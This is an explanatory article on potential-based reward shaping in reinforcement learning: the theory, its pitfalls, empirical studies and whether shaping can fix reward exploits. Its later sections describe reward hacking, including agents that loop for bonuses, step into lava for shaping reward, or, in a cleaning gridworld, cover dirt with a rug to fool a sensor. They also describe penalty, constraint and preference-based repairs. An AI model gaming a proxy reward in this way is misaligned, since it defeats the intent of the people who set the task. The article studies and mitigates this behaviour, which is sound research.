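The ideal potential for a state is the best return available from it, because then the learner has almost nothing left to learn. Nobody knows these returns in advance, so designers must estimate them. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments, an agent crosses a grid, receiving a reward of −1 for each step. Each move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise takes the agent in a random direction. The researchers set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away has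 a potential of −10. In a version where the agent must collect numbered flags in order, the potential also rises with each flag.

A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high avoid this problem. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

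### How the episode ends

When an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent's actions can affect the final state s_N. Grześ (2017) gives an example with two end states in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. For any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), shaping makes the agent choose the state that gives no reward.

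The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up, as the −9 does in the corridor. Klassen's own diagram instead gives the goal a potential of 9, so the reward for the last step is still 100. This is harmless with only one goal, because every run that finishes gets the same extra 9.

Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step. That doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the two ends could have potentials of 1,000 and 10 instead.

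Time limits need the same care, since they can stop an episode in any state. Suppose reaching the corridor's goal gives a reward of only 4 and every episode stops after four steps. Walking straight to the goal has a return of −3 + 4 = 1. An agent that wastes steps and runs out of time in the third position has an original return of −4. If the potential there is still 6 when the episode stops, the shaped return is 2, so running out of time scores higher than reaching the goal. The potential must therefore be zero when time runs out, even though the same position keeps its potential of 6 in the middle of an episode.

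Whether a task ends also determines whether adding a constant to every reward is safe. At γ = 0.99, giving every state a potential of −100 adds 1 to each step, which is harmless in a task that never ends. In a task with episodes, the last step must add 100 instead of 1, because the end state has a potential of zero. Without the full 100, the agent has a reason to prolong the episode, like the roundabout car that earned nothing more after it arrived.

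### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potentials as training goes on, for example when better estimates become available. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward has the form

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the version in force at step k. Each arrival must use the version that will apply when the agent leaves again.

Suppose a state's potential falls from 6 to 2 as the agent arrives, and ignore discounting. Shaping will subtract 2 when the agent leaves, so it should add 2 when the agent arrives. If the program uses the old potential and adds 6 instead, the agent gains a net reward of 4 by passing through. If the potential measures how unfamiliar a state is, it falls with every visit, so the agent could easily exploit this mistake by visiting unfamiliar states for the net reward.

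The proof also requires the potentials to be bounded and, in episodic tasks, to be zero at the end of each episode. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later, which can introduce another error. Bahrpeyma explains that if a program updates a stored step's arrival potential but keeps its old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the correct form, but each revision then slightly changes the shaped problem the agent faces.

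Bahrpeyma also warns about potentials that depend on the agent's own estimates or stored experience. In his view, the theorem then applies to a larger problem whose states include everything the potential depends on, so it doesn't guarantee that the best policies in the original environment stay the same.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice is often about actions, such as "turn right here". In 2003 Wiewiora and two co-authors extended potentials to cover this, with Φ(s, a) scoring an action in a state:

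F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 8 and potentials of 5 and 0. Their shaped values are 5 and 8, so the worse action looks better. To choose correctly, the agent has to add the potentials back to the shaped values before comparing them.

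*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to turn any reward into potential form, so that experts wouldn't have to think in potentials. Advice written directly as potentials can cancel out. If an expert gives an action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, an agent that takes it in both gets 1 − 1 = 0 for moving between them.

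Their method trains a second table, Φ(s, a), on the negative of the expert's reward A(s, a). Once this table has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a). The agent thus receives the expert's reward on average, in potential form. Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived that the shaped values differ from the original ones only by the potentials at the start of training. If the second table started at zero, the agent would have nothing to add back.

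These claims can't both be right for every reward. If the shaping reward has come to equal the advice, the agent is maximising the original reward plus the advice, and bad advice can change which policy is best for that sum. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the derivation. The shaped values differ from the original ones by the current potentials, so correcting with the starting potentials is right only for the first action the agent ever takes.

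The original experiments hadn't revealed this because their advice was good. In one, the agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid to the bottom right corner, and the expert rewarded moves right or down. When agents received this reward directly, they got stuck in loops, while agents trained with the new method learned faster than agents without advice.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method with bad advice in a 2 × 2 grid. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the expert gave them a reward of 1 for moving away from it. The discount factor was 0.3. From a square next to the goal, an agent that counts the expert's reward as ordinary reward gets 1 for entering the goal, or at least 1.09 for moving away, coming back and moving away again. Agents using the method failed to learn the best policy, even when they explored more. Once they added back the current potentials, they learned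 the best policy, but with good advice they were now slower than agents without advice.

Behboudian and colleagues suggest leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice only to influence which actions the agent chooses, with a weight that falls to zero during training. Their agents reached the best policy with bad advice and learned faster with good advice. But the researchers chose how quickly the weight fell based on how good the advice was, which a designer may not know.

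### Keeping the best policy or the whole ranking

A change to the reward can leave the best policies unchanged and still reorder the others. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions worth 10, 5 and 0. If a new reward makes them worth 10, 0 and 5, the first action is still the best, but the other two have swapped places.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change that keeps the set of optimal policies in a given environment. In effect, one can choose any new value Ψ(s) for each state and then set the rewards so that

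expected (new reward + γΨ(s′)) ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were already optimal and for no others. The other actions can fall short by any amount. This allows far more than potentials do, but it doesn't contradict the converse, because checking the condition requires knowing both the environment and its optimal actions.

Far fewer changes to the reward preserve all comparisons between lotteries over runs. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible run, and every policy produces one. Skalse and colleagues proved that only three kinds of change, alone or in combination, preserve these comparisons: multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding a potential-based term with the same potential in every starting state, and changing the reward for moves that can never occur.

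A run that starts in a state with a potential of 5 loses 5 from its return, while a run that starts at 0 loses nothing. This can change which of two runs looks better, but not which policy is better, since every policy starts from the same mix of states. Moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action has a similar effect. If an action leads to a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability, giving a reward of 2 in both cases changes how single runs compare but leaves every policy's expected return the same.

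The table assumes that potentials are zero wherever an episode ends.

| Change to the reward | Best policies | Ranking of all policies | Comparisons of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Add potentials, equal in all starting states | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Add potentials that differ between starting states | Kept | Kept | May change |
| Move reward between chance outcomes, with the same average | Kept | Kept | May change |
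| Make any other change that keeps the optimal actions | Kept | May change | May change |

Whether a change preserves the full ranking of policies or only the best ones matters because trained agents often stop short of the best policy. If it preserves only the best ones, the old and new rewards form a hackable pair, so an agent can improve under the new reward while getting worse under the old one. With potential-based shaping, any gain in expected return under the new reward is an equal gain under the old one, including gains from exploits that the old reward already allowed.

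## What does that guarantee leave out when an agent learns?

Potential-based shaping does not change the differences in expected return between policies, but an agent in training never observes those differences. It receives the reward one step at a time, trains for a limited period and may settle on a poor policy. Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can therefore produce very different agents.

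Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this in 160 training runs that differed only in the reward, the task and how much the agent could see. They pre-registered the study, recording the conditions and main tests before the runs, so they couldn't pick flattering comparisons afterwards.

### Four rewards on two tasks

In both tasks, an agent has 324 steps to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A barrier with a single opening divides the grid. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and touching the lava ends the episode without reward. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 minus a penalty for the time taken. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. It trains for three million steps with PPO, a widely used algorithm.

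Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared training without shaping to training with three kinds of added reward:

- The straight-line potential is minus the direct distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start. It rises from −1 to 0 along the way.
- The shortest-path potential does the same with the length of the shortest route through the opening.
- The plain bonus pays for every rise in the straight-line potential and charges nothing for a fall, so it lacks the potential-based form.

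Each run's score is its success rate averaged over all of training, from 0 to 1. The table gives the differences in this score between groups of ten runs, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Task | Comparison | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Shortest path minus no shaping | +0.27 (0.09 to 0.48) | +0.35 (0.18 to 0.54) |
| Lava | Shortest path minus straight line | +0.39 (0.18 to 0.60) | +0.34 (0.15 to 0.54) |
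| Lava | Straight line minus no shaping | −0.12 (−0.39 to 0.16) | +0.02 (−0.23 to 0.26) |
| Wall | Shortest path minus no shaping | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.09) | −0.29 (−0.57 to −0.02) |
| Wall | Shortest path minus straight line | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.06) | −0.17 (−0.46 to 0.09) |
| Wall | Straight line minus no shaping | +0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09) | −0.12 (−0.16 to −0.07) |
| Lava | Plain bonus minus straight line | −0.45 (−0.65 to −0.24) | not run |
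| Wall | Plain bonus minus straight line | −0.90 (−0.94 to −0.86) | not run |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where agents without shaping mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. With the wider view, they hadn't crossed the lava line in 88 percent of the episodes where they ran out of time. The advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the wider view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007).

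In the wall task, agents without shaping already scored about 0.9, which left little to gain. With the narrower view, the straight-line potential slowed learning. The loss was larger with the shortest-path potential, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests and came mainly from three runs that never learned.

The agent failed to learn in all 20 runs with the plain bonus. An agent can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again in six actions, and each cycle earns up to 0.118. Repeating the cycle forever has a discounted value of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The agents looped in nearly every test episode, much like the bicycle that rode in circles. The straight-line potential uses the same distances, so the form of the bonus caused the failure.

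### Payment for stepping into lava

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, including in lava. If all other potentials are negative, dying raises the potential to zero in one step. Halfway to the goal, where the straight-line potential is −0.5, a step into lava gives a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12.

Shaping adds a discounted total of exactly 1 to every episode that ends in lava or at the goal, so over a whole episode, dying has no advantage over reaching the goal. Only the goal also gives the task's own reward. But early in training, an agent has rarely reached the goal, so the large reward for stepping into lava is among the clearest signals it gets.

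With the wider view, 53.3% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 22.5% without shaping. With the narrower view, the shares were 58.2%, 43.0% and 18.7%. The straight-line potential probably did worst because it also draws the agent directly towards the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted the increase from the mathematics, but they treat these comparisons as exploratory because they did not pre-register them.

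They also tried lowering the potential by a further 0.118 on squares next to lava. This made no detectable difference to learning, and the early death rate was 0.563. Such a penalty has little effect because, under the terminal rule, an agent that loses 0.118 by approaching the lava gets it back by stepping in. In a simulator these deaths only waste time, but a physical robot might not survive long enough to learn the optimal policy.

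### Payment for standing still

Negative potentials also reward an agent for standing still. At the start of these tasks, where the potential is −1 and γ is 0.99, this reward is 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over all 324 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives about 2.04, with 0.94 from the task and 1.1 from shaping.

Discounting reverses the order. Standing still is worth about 0.96 and reaching the goal about 1.78, so going to the goal remains optimal. PPO is designed to maximize the discounted return, but it learns from estimates over short stretches of experience. The software in this study also rescaled the rewards according to their typical size, which depends partly on the rewards for standing still.

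This seemed to explain a failure in the wall task. With the narrower view, in 3 of the 10 runs that used the shortest-path potential, the agent never learned and circled until time ran out. In those runs, an episode that timed out had a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal. A designer who watched only the total reward per episode would have thought the circling agents were doing better.

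To test the explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead of a reward. The reward for standing still can't be the whole cause, because without it 2 of 10 runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. Their average score was 0.32 below that of agents without shaping (interval 0.12 to 0.55).

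The shift also cancelled almost all of the reward for reaching the goal. The shortest path is 12 squares long, so the potential one square from the goal became 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. The last step subtracts this from a task reward of about 0.94, which leaves about 0.02.

The cause of the loops is still unknown. It may be the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict returns. With shaping, the critic has to predict the return minus the potential, and the potential depends on the agent's position on a map it can't see. A narrow view could make this prediction harder. The pre-registered test found no sign that the width of the view changed the benefit of shaping, but its intervals were wide.

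The study used two small grids and one algorithm with one set of settings, so its death and failure rates are weak evidence about other tasks. It also calculated the potentials from a complete map, which designers often lack. It does show that a reward can satisfy the theorem and still make learning slower or more dangerous.

### Choosing the constant in a potential

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state does not change how those states rank, but it can determine whether an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* through the first update in Q-learning. If every estimate starts at q, the first error for an action is reward + γq − q, so the estimate rises if the reward is greater than (1 − γ)q and falls if it is smaller. Shaping guides the agent well if it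 puts the reward above this threshold for steps in the right direction and below it for other steps.

Even the ideal potential, the best return available from each state, can miss the threshold. It gives optimal actions a shaped reward of zero and all other actions a negative reward. If the agent's estimates start at 1, every action, including the optimal one, at first returns less than estimated, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. If they start at −1, a poor action can look good after one try, so the agent keeps repeating it. On a 25 × 25 grid, agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps, while agents whose estimates started at zero learned it quickly.

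The remedy is to shift the potential until the total reward for an ordinary step matches the threshold. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and estimates that start at zero, a step in the right direction looks bad unless shaping adds more than 1. Lowering every non-terminal potential by 20 adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, which cancels the −1.

In a grid task where only the goal gave a reward, agents learned within the 250,000 training steps only when the shift matched the starting estimates. With a reward of −1 per step and the matching shift, agents either learned very quickly or didn't learn at all. Lowering the potentials by 20 adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, so some agents kept returning to a square where time had once run out, which is the same problem as in the lava example.

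Experiments with neural networks on two standard control tasks supported the general idea. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of -1, only shifts that added 0 or 1 per step produced agents that reliably solved the task, and adding 1 worked best. In Cart Pole, where every step gives a reward of +1, any shift that increased this reward ruined learning.

Another problem arises when progress comes in small amounts, and no constant fixes it. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 10 to 10.05 gives 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05, so the agent loses reward for a small improvement. With negative potentials, a small step backwards can earn reward. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large enough to outweigh discounting.

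### The agent's own estimates as the potential

Designing a good potential takes knowledge of the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for that knowledge by using the agent's current estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential. The potential improves as the agent learns.

They proved that learning with a table converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In experiments on 40 Atari games, which used neural networks and γ = 0.99, the η that worked best overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the limit, so the proof doesn't cover it.

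With the best scale for each game, the score rose by more than 10 percent in 21 of the 40 games and fell in 6. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because each game used whichever of six scales had done best on it over five runs. The median score across games, measured relative to human players, rose from 45 to 60 percent.

Some of the gain may also have come from larger updates rather than guidance. For a simple learning rule, Adamczyk and colleagues showed that the method is equivalent to dividing the rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by the same amount. At a scale of η = 2, that triples the learning rate. The equivalence is only partial for the different rule that the Atari agents used.

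### Exploration bonuses

When rewards are rare, designers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but an agent can keep collecting the bonus instead of doing its task. In a well-known example, an agent that earned a bonus for seeing things it could not predict kept watching a screen of random images.

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert such a bonus into a policy-preserving form. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when it loses all the bonus it has collected, adjusted for discounting. They prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in episodic tasks, provided no bonus depends on actions the agent has yet to take.

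The basic version has the guarantee, but it often failed. Its steady bonuses and one huge deduction can teach the agent that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though the goal is there. A normalised version first subtracts the average bonus, so a typical step adds nothing.

In DoorKey, the grid game with a locked door, the bonus in the hardest setting often changed which policy was best. Agents with the normalised version learned the task after 1.26 million steps and then needed 51 moves per episode on average. Agents with the ordinary bonus took 6.07 million steps and then needed 62 moves. Agents with the basic version or no bonus never learned the task.

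In an easier setting, the ordinary bonus led to the fastest learning. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned about the deduction too early and explored less as a result. Since the deduction makes the bonuses worthless over a whole episode, they can guide an agent only until it learns this.

Long episodes cause a worse problem, because the deduction needed to cancel a bonus grows with every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, the last step must deduct about 23,000 to cancel a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps earlier. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversion on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long episodes. Agents with either version never scored a point.

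Generalized Reward Matching allows the deduction to come sooner. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* proves that this method covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies. In Montezuma's Revenge, deducting each bonus one step later worked best among the delays tested, but these agents still scored significantly less than those given the unconverted bonus.

Fading out the bonus, as Behboudian and colleagues had proposed, worked well at first, but scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. Agents apparently needed the bonus to keep scoring in this game.

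The 2025 paper's own method keeps separate estimates of the task's rewards and the bonuses, and it corrects a bonus only when that bonus would make a worse action look best. The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the algorithm settles only on policies that changing a single action would not clearly improve.

A version that phased in the corrections during training scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus, with 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). But like fading, this method gained speed by delaying the guarantee. The corrections reached full strength only at the end, so for most of training the agent could pursue an uncorrected or partly corrected bonus.

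### Potentials from language models

A language model can supply either a complete reward or just a potential. With a potential, the model's mistakes should slow learning without changing which policies are best.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, ask a small model that can read images and text which of two images is closer to a goal described in words. A second network learns a score from these choices, as a reward model does. The method maps the scores to a range from 0 to 0.9 and uses them as potentials. The goal gives a reward of 1, so reaching it still earns a positive reward after the last potential is subtracted.

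They rely on earlier theorems for policy invariance, so their new evidence is about learning speed. In simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, agents learned faster with potential-based shaping than with the task reward alone, averaged over five runs per task. Adding the learned scores directly to the task reward, without the potential-based form, interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks.

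The model chose correctly 48 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the same position would be correct 49.5 percent of the time. In four of the seven tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80 percent of comparisons. On tasks where its accuracy was no better than chance, shaping helped only slightly.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with labels of known accuracy in a door-opening task and trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. When most labels were wrong, agents at first learned more slowly than with the task reward alone. They still learned the task eventually, even when every label was wrong, and ended up ahead of the agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that misdirected shaping may have made the agents explore more. The result supports the claim that errors in a potential do limited harm, but only for one task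 with a single goal.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) offer a proof but almost no evidence about learning. In their method, a language model divides a task into subgoals and rates the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They argue that using this rating as a potential preserves the optimal policies no matter how wrong the ratings are. They checked this on a three-state example, where even potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards left the best policy unchanged.

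That example has no subgoals, and the proof has a gap when the subgoal changes. The published algorithm rates a state against the old subgoal when the agent arrives, but against the new one when it leaves. Ignoring discounting, an agent that finishes a subgoal with a rating of 1 and starts the next with a rating of 0.2 keeps 0.8 in shaping reward, so a poorly chosen sequence of subgoals could change which policy is best. Devlin and Kudenko's form for changing potentials avoids this mistake.

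In the training experiment, Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off because rating every step on their hardware would have taken weeks. The experiment therefore tested only the subgoals, with three short runs for each method. Agents with subgoals succeeded in 9.3 percent of episodes and ordinary agents in 28.1 percent, with wide, overlapping intervals. The program that checked for completed subgoals never recognised the model's wording, so every agent stayed on its first subgoal.

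## Can shaping remove an exploit that the reward already contains?

Because potential-based shaping leaves the best policies as they were, it can't spoil a sound reward, but it can't fix a faulty one either.

### Why the exploit survives

Shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, which Skalse and colleagues state for all policies, not just the optimal ones. If J is a policy's return under the proxy and J′ is its return under the shaped proxy, then for any two policies

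J′(π) − J′(π′) = J(π) − J(π′)

Suppose the proxy ranks an exploit above honest behaviour and the true reward ranks it below. Shaping the proxy changes neither its ranking of the two nor the margin between them. The same is true of every pair of policies, so the proxy and the true reward disagree about the same pairs before and after shaping, and shaping neither removes exploits nor adds new ones.

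For example, let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose an agent can either loop at its starting point for a reward of 2 per step or walk to a finish line that gives a reward of 25 on the fifth step. The designer wants it to finish. Looping forever has a discounted return of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, and finishing has one of 25 × 0.9⁴ = 16.4, so the best policy is to loop.

If the starting point has a potential of −5 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping adds 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 to each loop. Looping then gives a reward of 2.5 per step and is worth 25. Shaping also adds 5 when the agent leaves the starting point, so finishing is worth 21.4. Looping is still worth 3.6 more than finishing.

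| Change to the reward | Looping | Finishing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16.4 | Looping |
| Potential of −5 at the start | 25 | 21.4 | Looping |
| Double every reward | 40 | 32.8 | Looping |
| Subtract 1 from each looping step | 10 | 16.4 | Finishing |

The change in the last row repairs the reward function by lowering the reward for the exploit without changing the reward for the route to the finish. Any deduction above 0.36 per step would be enough, because looping would then yield less than 1.64 per step and be worth less than 16.4.

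No valid potential produces this deduction. Taking 1 off each loop would require a potential of 10 at the starting point, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Leaving the rewards along the route unchanged would then require dividing the potential by 0.9 at each step, giving 11.1 at the next state and 16.9 at the end state. But the potential must be zero where an episode ends. Keeping 16.9 there would achieve the repair, but only because the shaping would no longer be policy-invariant.

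*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that the only changes to a reward function that keep the ranking of all policies are potential-based shaping, positive scaling, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward, and combinations of these. A repair has to change that ranking, so it must include some other kind of change.

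Jenner and colleagues show that no added term can preserve the best policies for every reward and also change the order of the others. Such a term could have helped keep an agent that falls short of the best policy from settling on an exploit. To see why none exists, suppose the original reward is zero everywhere. All policies then tie for best, and a term that preserves the best policies must leave them tied. The term therefore gives every policy the same return, so adding it to any other reward shifts all the returns equally and leaves their order unchanged. A designer can still reorder the inferior policies alone, but only by tailoring the change to a particular reward and its optimal actions.

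### Which policy an agent reaches first

Shaping can still affect what an agent learns early on. With the potential of −5, an agent that has tried each action once has received 2.5 for looping and 5 for leaving, so it will probably leave. Without shaping, it would have received 2 for looping and 0 for leaving, so it would probably loop. If training stops early enough, the shaped agent may head for the finish, which would make the exploit appear fixed.

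Shaping can hide an exploit only until the agent finds it by exploring. Once the agent has learned that the route is worth 21.4, it needs to try only one loop before setting off to learn that looping first is worth more, at 2.5 + 0.9 × 21.4 = 21.8.

### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (October 2026), Osei trained an agent on a shaped proxy reward with a known exploit, then tried to remove the exploit with a penalty. The agent is a cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time, or it can put a rug over the dirt. A sensor counts the squares that look clean, and the proxy reward is the increase in that count. The true reward is the number of deliveries to the bin.

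Picking up dirt raises the sensor count as much as covering it does, and dropping the dirt in the bin adds nothing. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered all the dirt averaged a sensor count of 24.0 and made no deliveries, while a policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and made 3.6 deliveries.

Rewards were too rare for the agent to learn much by chance, so Osei added potential-based shaping. The potential rises as the robot approaches the nearest dirt or, if it is carrying some, the bin. After 500 episodes of training on this shaped proxy, the agent covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Shaping had rewarded it for carrying dirt towards the bin, but this added no lasting incentive to deliver dirt rather than cover it.

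Osei then subtracted 2 whenever the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The new agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

A simple count explains why such a penalty can work. If dirt has disappeared from the sensor's view by the end of an episode, the robot has covered it, delivered it or kept it. So

rise in sensor count = deliveries + penalised events

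Without discounting, subtracting 1 for each penalised event would turn the proxy into the true reward. A penalty of 2 gives deliveries minus penalised events. The identity also implies that if a strict limit allowed at most K penalised events per episode, deliveries could never fall more than K short of the rise in the sensor count. Osei calls the method "constrained" but tested only the fixed penalty, leaving the strict limit to future work.

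The experiment is weak evidence that the penalty works. It used a single layout, and the penalised agent trained for 300 more episodes than the first agent. Half of its training data also came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the level of the agent without a penalty, so the demonstrations probably account for much of the improvement.

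Osei also writes that the final policy neither hid nor abandoned dirt, but the reported numbers contradict this. The penalised agent had one penalised event and covered nothing, so it must have picked up a unit and kept it. Discounting may be the reason. With γ at 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes 30 steps after the pickup has a weight of only 2 × 0.95³⁰ = 0.43, less than the reward of 1 for the pickup. (Another inconsistency is that both agents end with a sensor count of 23, although the count supposedly rose by 2 for one and by 3 for the other on the same layout.)

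### Fixed penalties and adjustable ones

How large a penalty must be depends on the environment. A deduction of 1 stops the agent from looping when each loop gives a reward of 2. In another environment where each loop gives 2.8, the same deduction leaves 1.8 per step, or 18 in total, and the agent loops again.

A very large penalty can also fail. For example, a car may learn never to move because the penalty for collisions is too high. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes tests of fixed penalties on a simulated robot. The robot collected reward but incurred enormous penalties when the penalty weight was 1, and when the weight was 5, it avoided the penalties but never learned to collect any reward.

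The alternative is to set a limit on the unwanted behaviour and let training find the weight. This is called a Lagrangian method. After each round of training, it updates the weight as follows:

new weight = old weight + step size × (measured amount − limit)

If the result is negative, the weight becomes zero. Suppose the limit for the looping agent is zero, a looping policy counts as 1, and the step size is 0.1. After three rounds of looping, the penalty is 0.3 per step and looping is worth 17, so the agent continues. After four rounds, looping is worth 16 and the agent switches to finishing. If the limit allowed some looping, the weight would fall again whenever the agent looped less than the limit.

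Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should use limits of this kind for any non-negotiable requirement. Closing an exploit is usually such a requirement, since nobody wants a compromise between cleaning up dirt and hiding it. One of their arguments is that for some problems, no fixed penalty weight gives the right answer. In their example, the task is to choose an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. But adding a fixed penalty of c × sin x gives 90 degrees for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees for any c above 1, where cos x is largest. An adjustable weight found the right angle, although it needed an update rule with strong damping.

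Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding an acceptable fixed penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed penalty weights with strict limits in heating and ventilation, where a controller has to save energy while keeping rooms comfortable. The study isn't about reward hacking, but it shows how badly a fixed weight can transfer. In one set of tests, a planner chose its actions using a model of the building. On the 30 training scenarios, a discomfort weight of 10,000 worked as well as a strict limit, and a weight of 3,000 scored 7.5 percent worse. On 48 new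 buildings, the weight of 10,000 scored 3.9 percent worse than the strict limit, and the weight of 3,000 scored 379 percent worse.

Chen and colleagues also trained agents with PPO. Agents with a fixed penalty never learned to keep the rooms comfortable. In a third group, each action was replaced by the nearest one that a model predicted would keep the rooms comfortable. These agents met the comfort requirement from the start and performed best early on. They got worse with long training, however, and the agents with an adjustable weight overtook them. Each group had only two or three runs.

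An adjustable weight has its own drawbacks. The agent breaks the limit while the weight is still rising, the weight can oscillate, and the limit applies only on average. More importantly, the method sets only the size of the penalty, so somebody still has to notice that the robot is covering dirt and write a program that detects it.

### Learning the correction from comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) finds what to correct by comparing runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill introduced it in 2025 in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which they revised in 2026. The method starts from a proxy that a person has written and adds a learned correction g to the reward for each move:

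repaired reward = proxy + g

The correction g starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired reward and pairs its runs with runs of a reference policy. A person chooses the better run in each pair, and a network learns g from all the choices so far, which gives the repaired reward for the next round.

The reference policy mainly needs to differ from the exploit, so that comparing the two exposes the exploit. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the reference policy, the results hardly changed.

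The network that learns g minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = misfit to the choices + λ₁ × (corrections where the proxy was right) + λ₂ × (corrections to preferred runs where the proxy was wrong)

The first part uses the same formula as a reward model, with each run's repaired return as its score. The second and third parts square the discounted sum of a run's corrections. The second part covers both runs in every pair that the original proxy ranked correctly, which discourages unnecessary changes. The third covers only the better run in each pair that the proxy ranked wrongly.

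Suppose the looping agent from earlier has a reference policy that walks to the finish. The proxy gives the looping run 20 and the finishing run 16.4, so the formula predicts that a person would prefer the finishing run less than 3 percent of the time. If the person does prefer it, the network could fit that choice equally well by raising the finishing run's reward by 10 or lowering the looping run's reward by 10. Either change would bring the predicted probability to 99.8 percent. The third part of the loss penalises only the first option, so the network lowers the looping run's reward.

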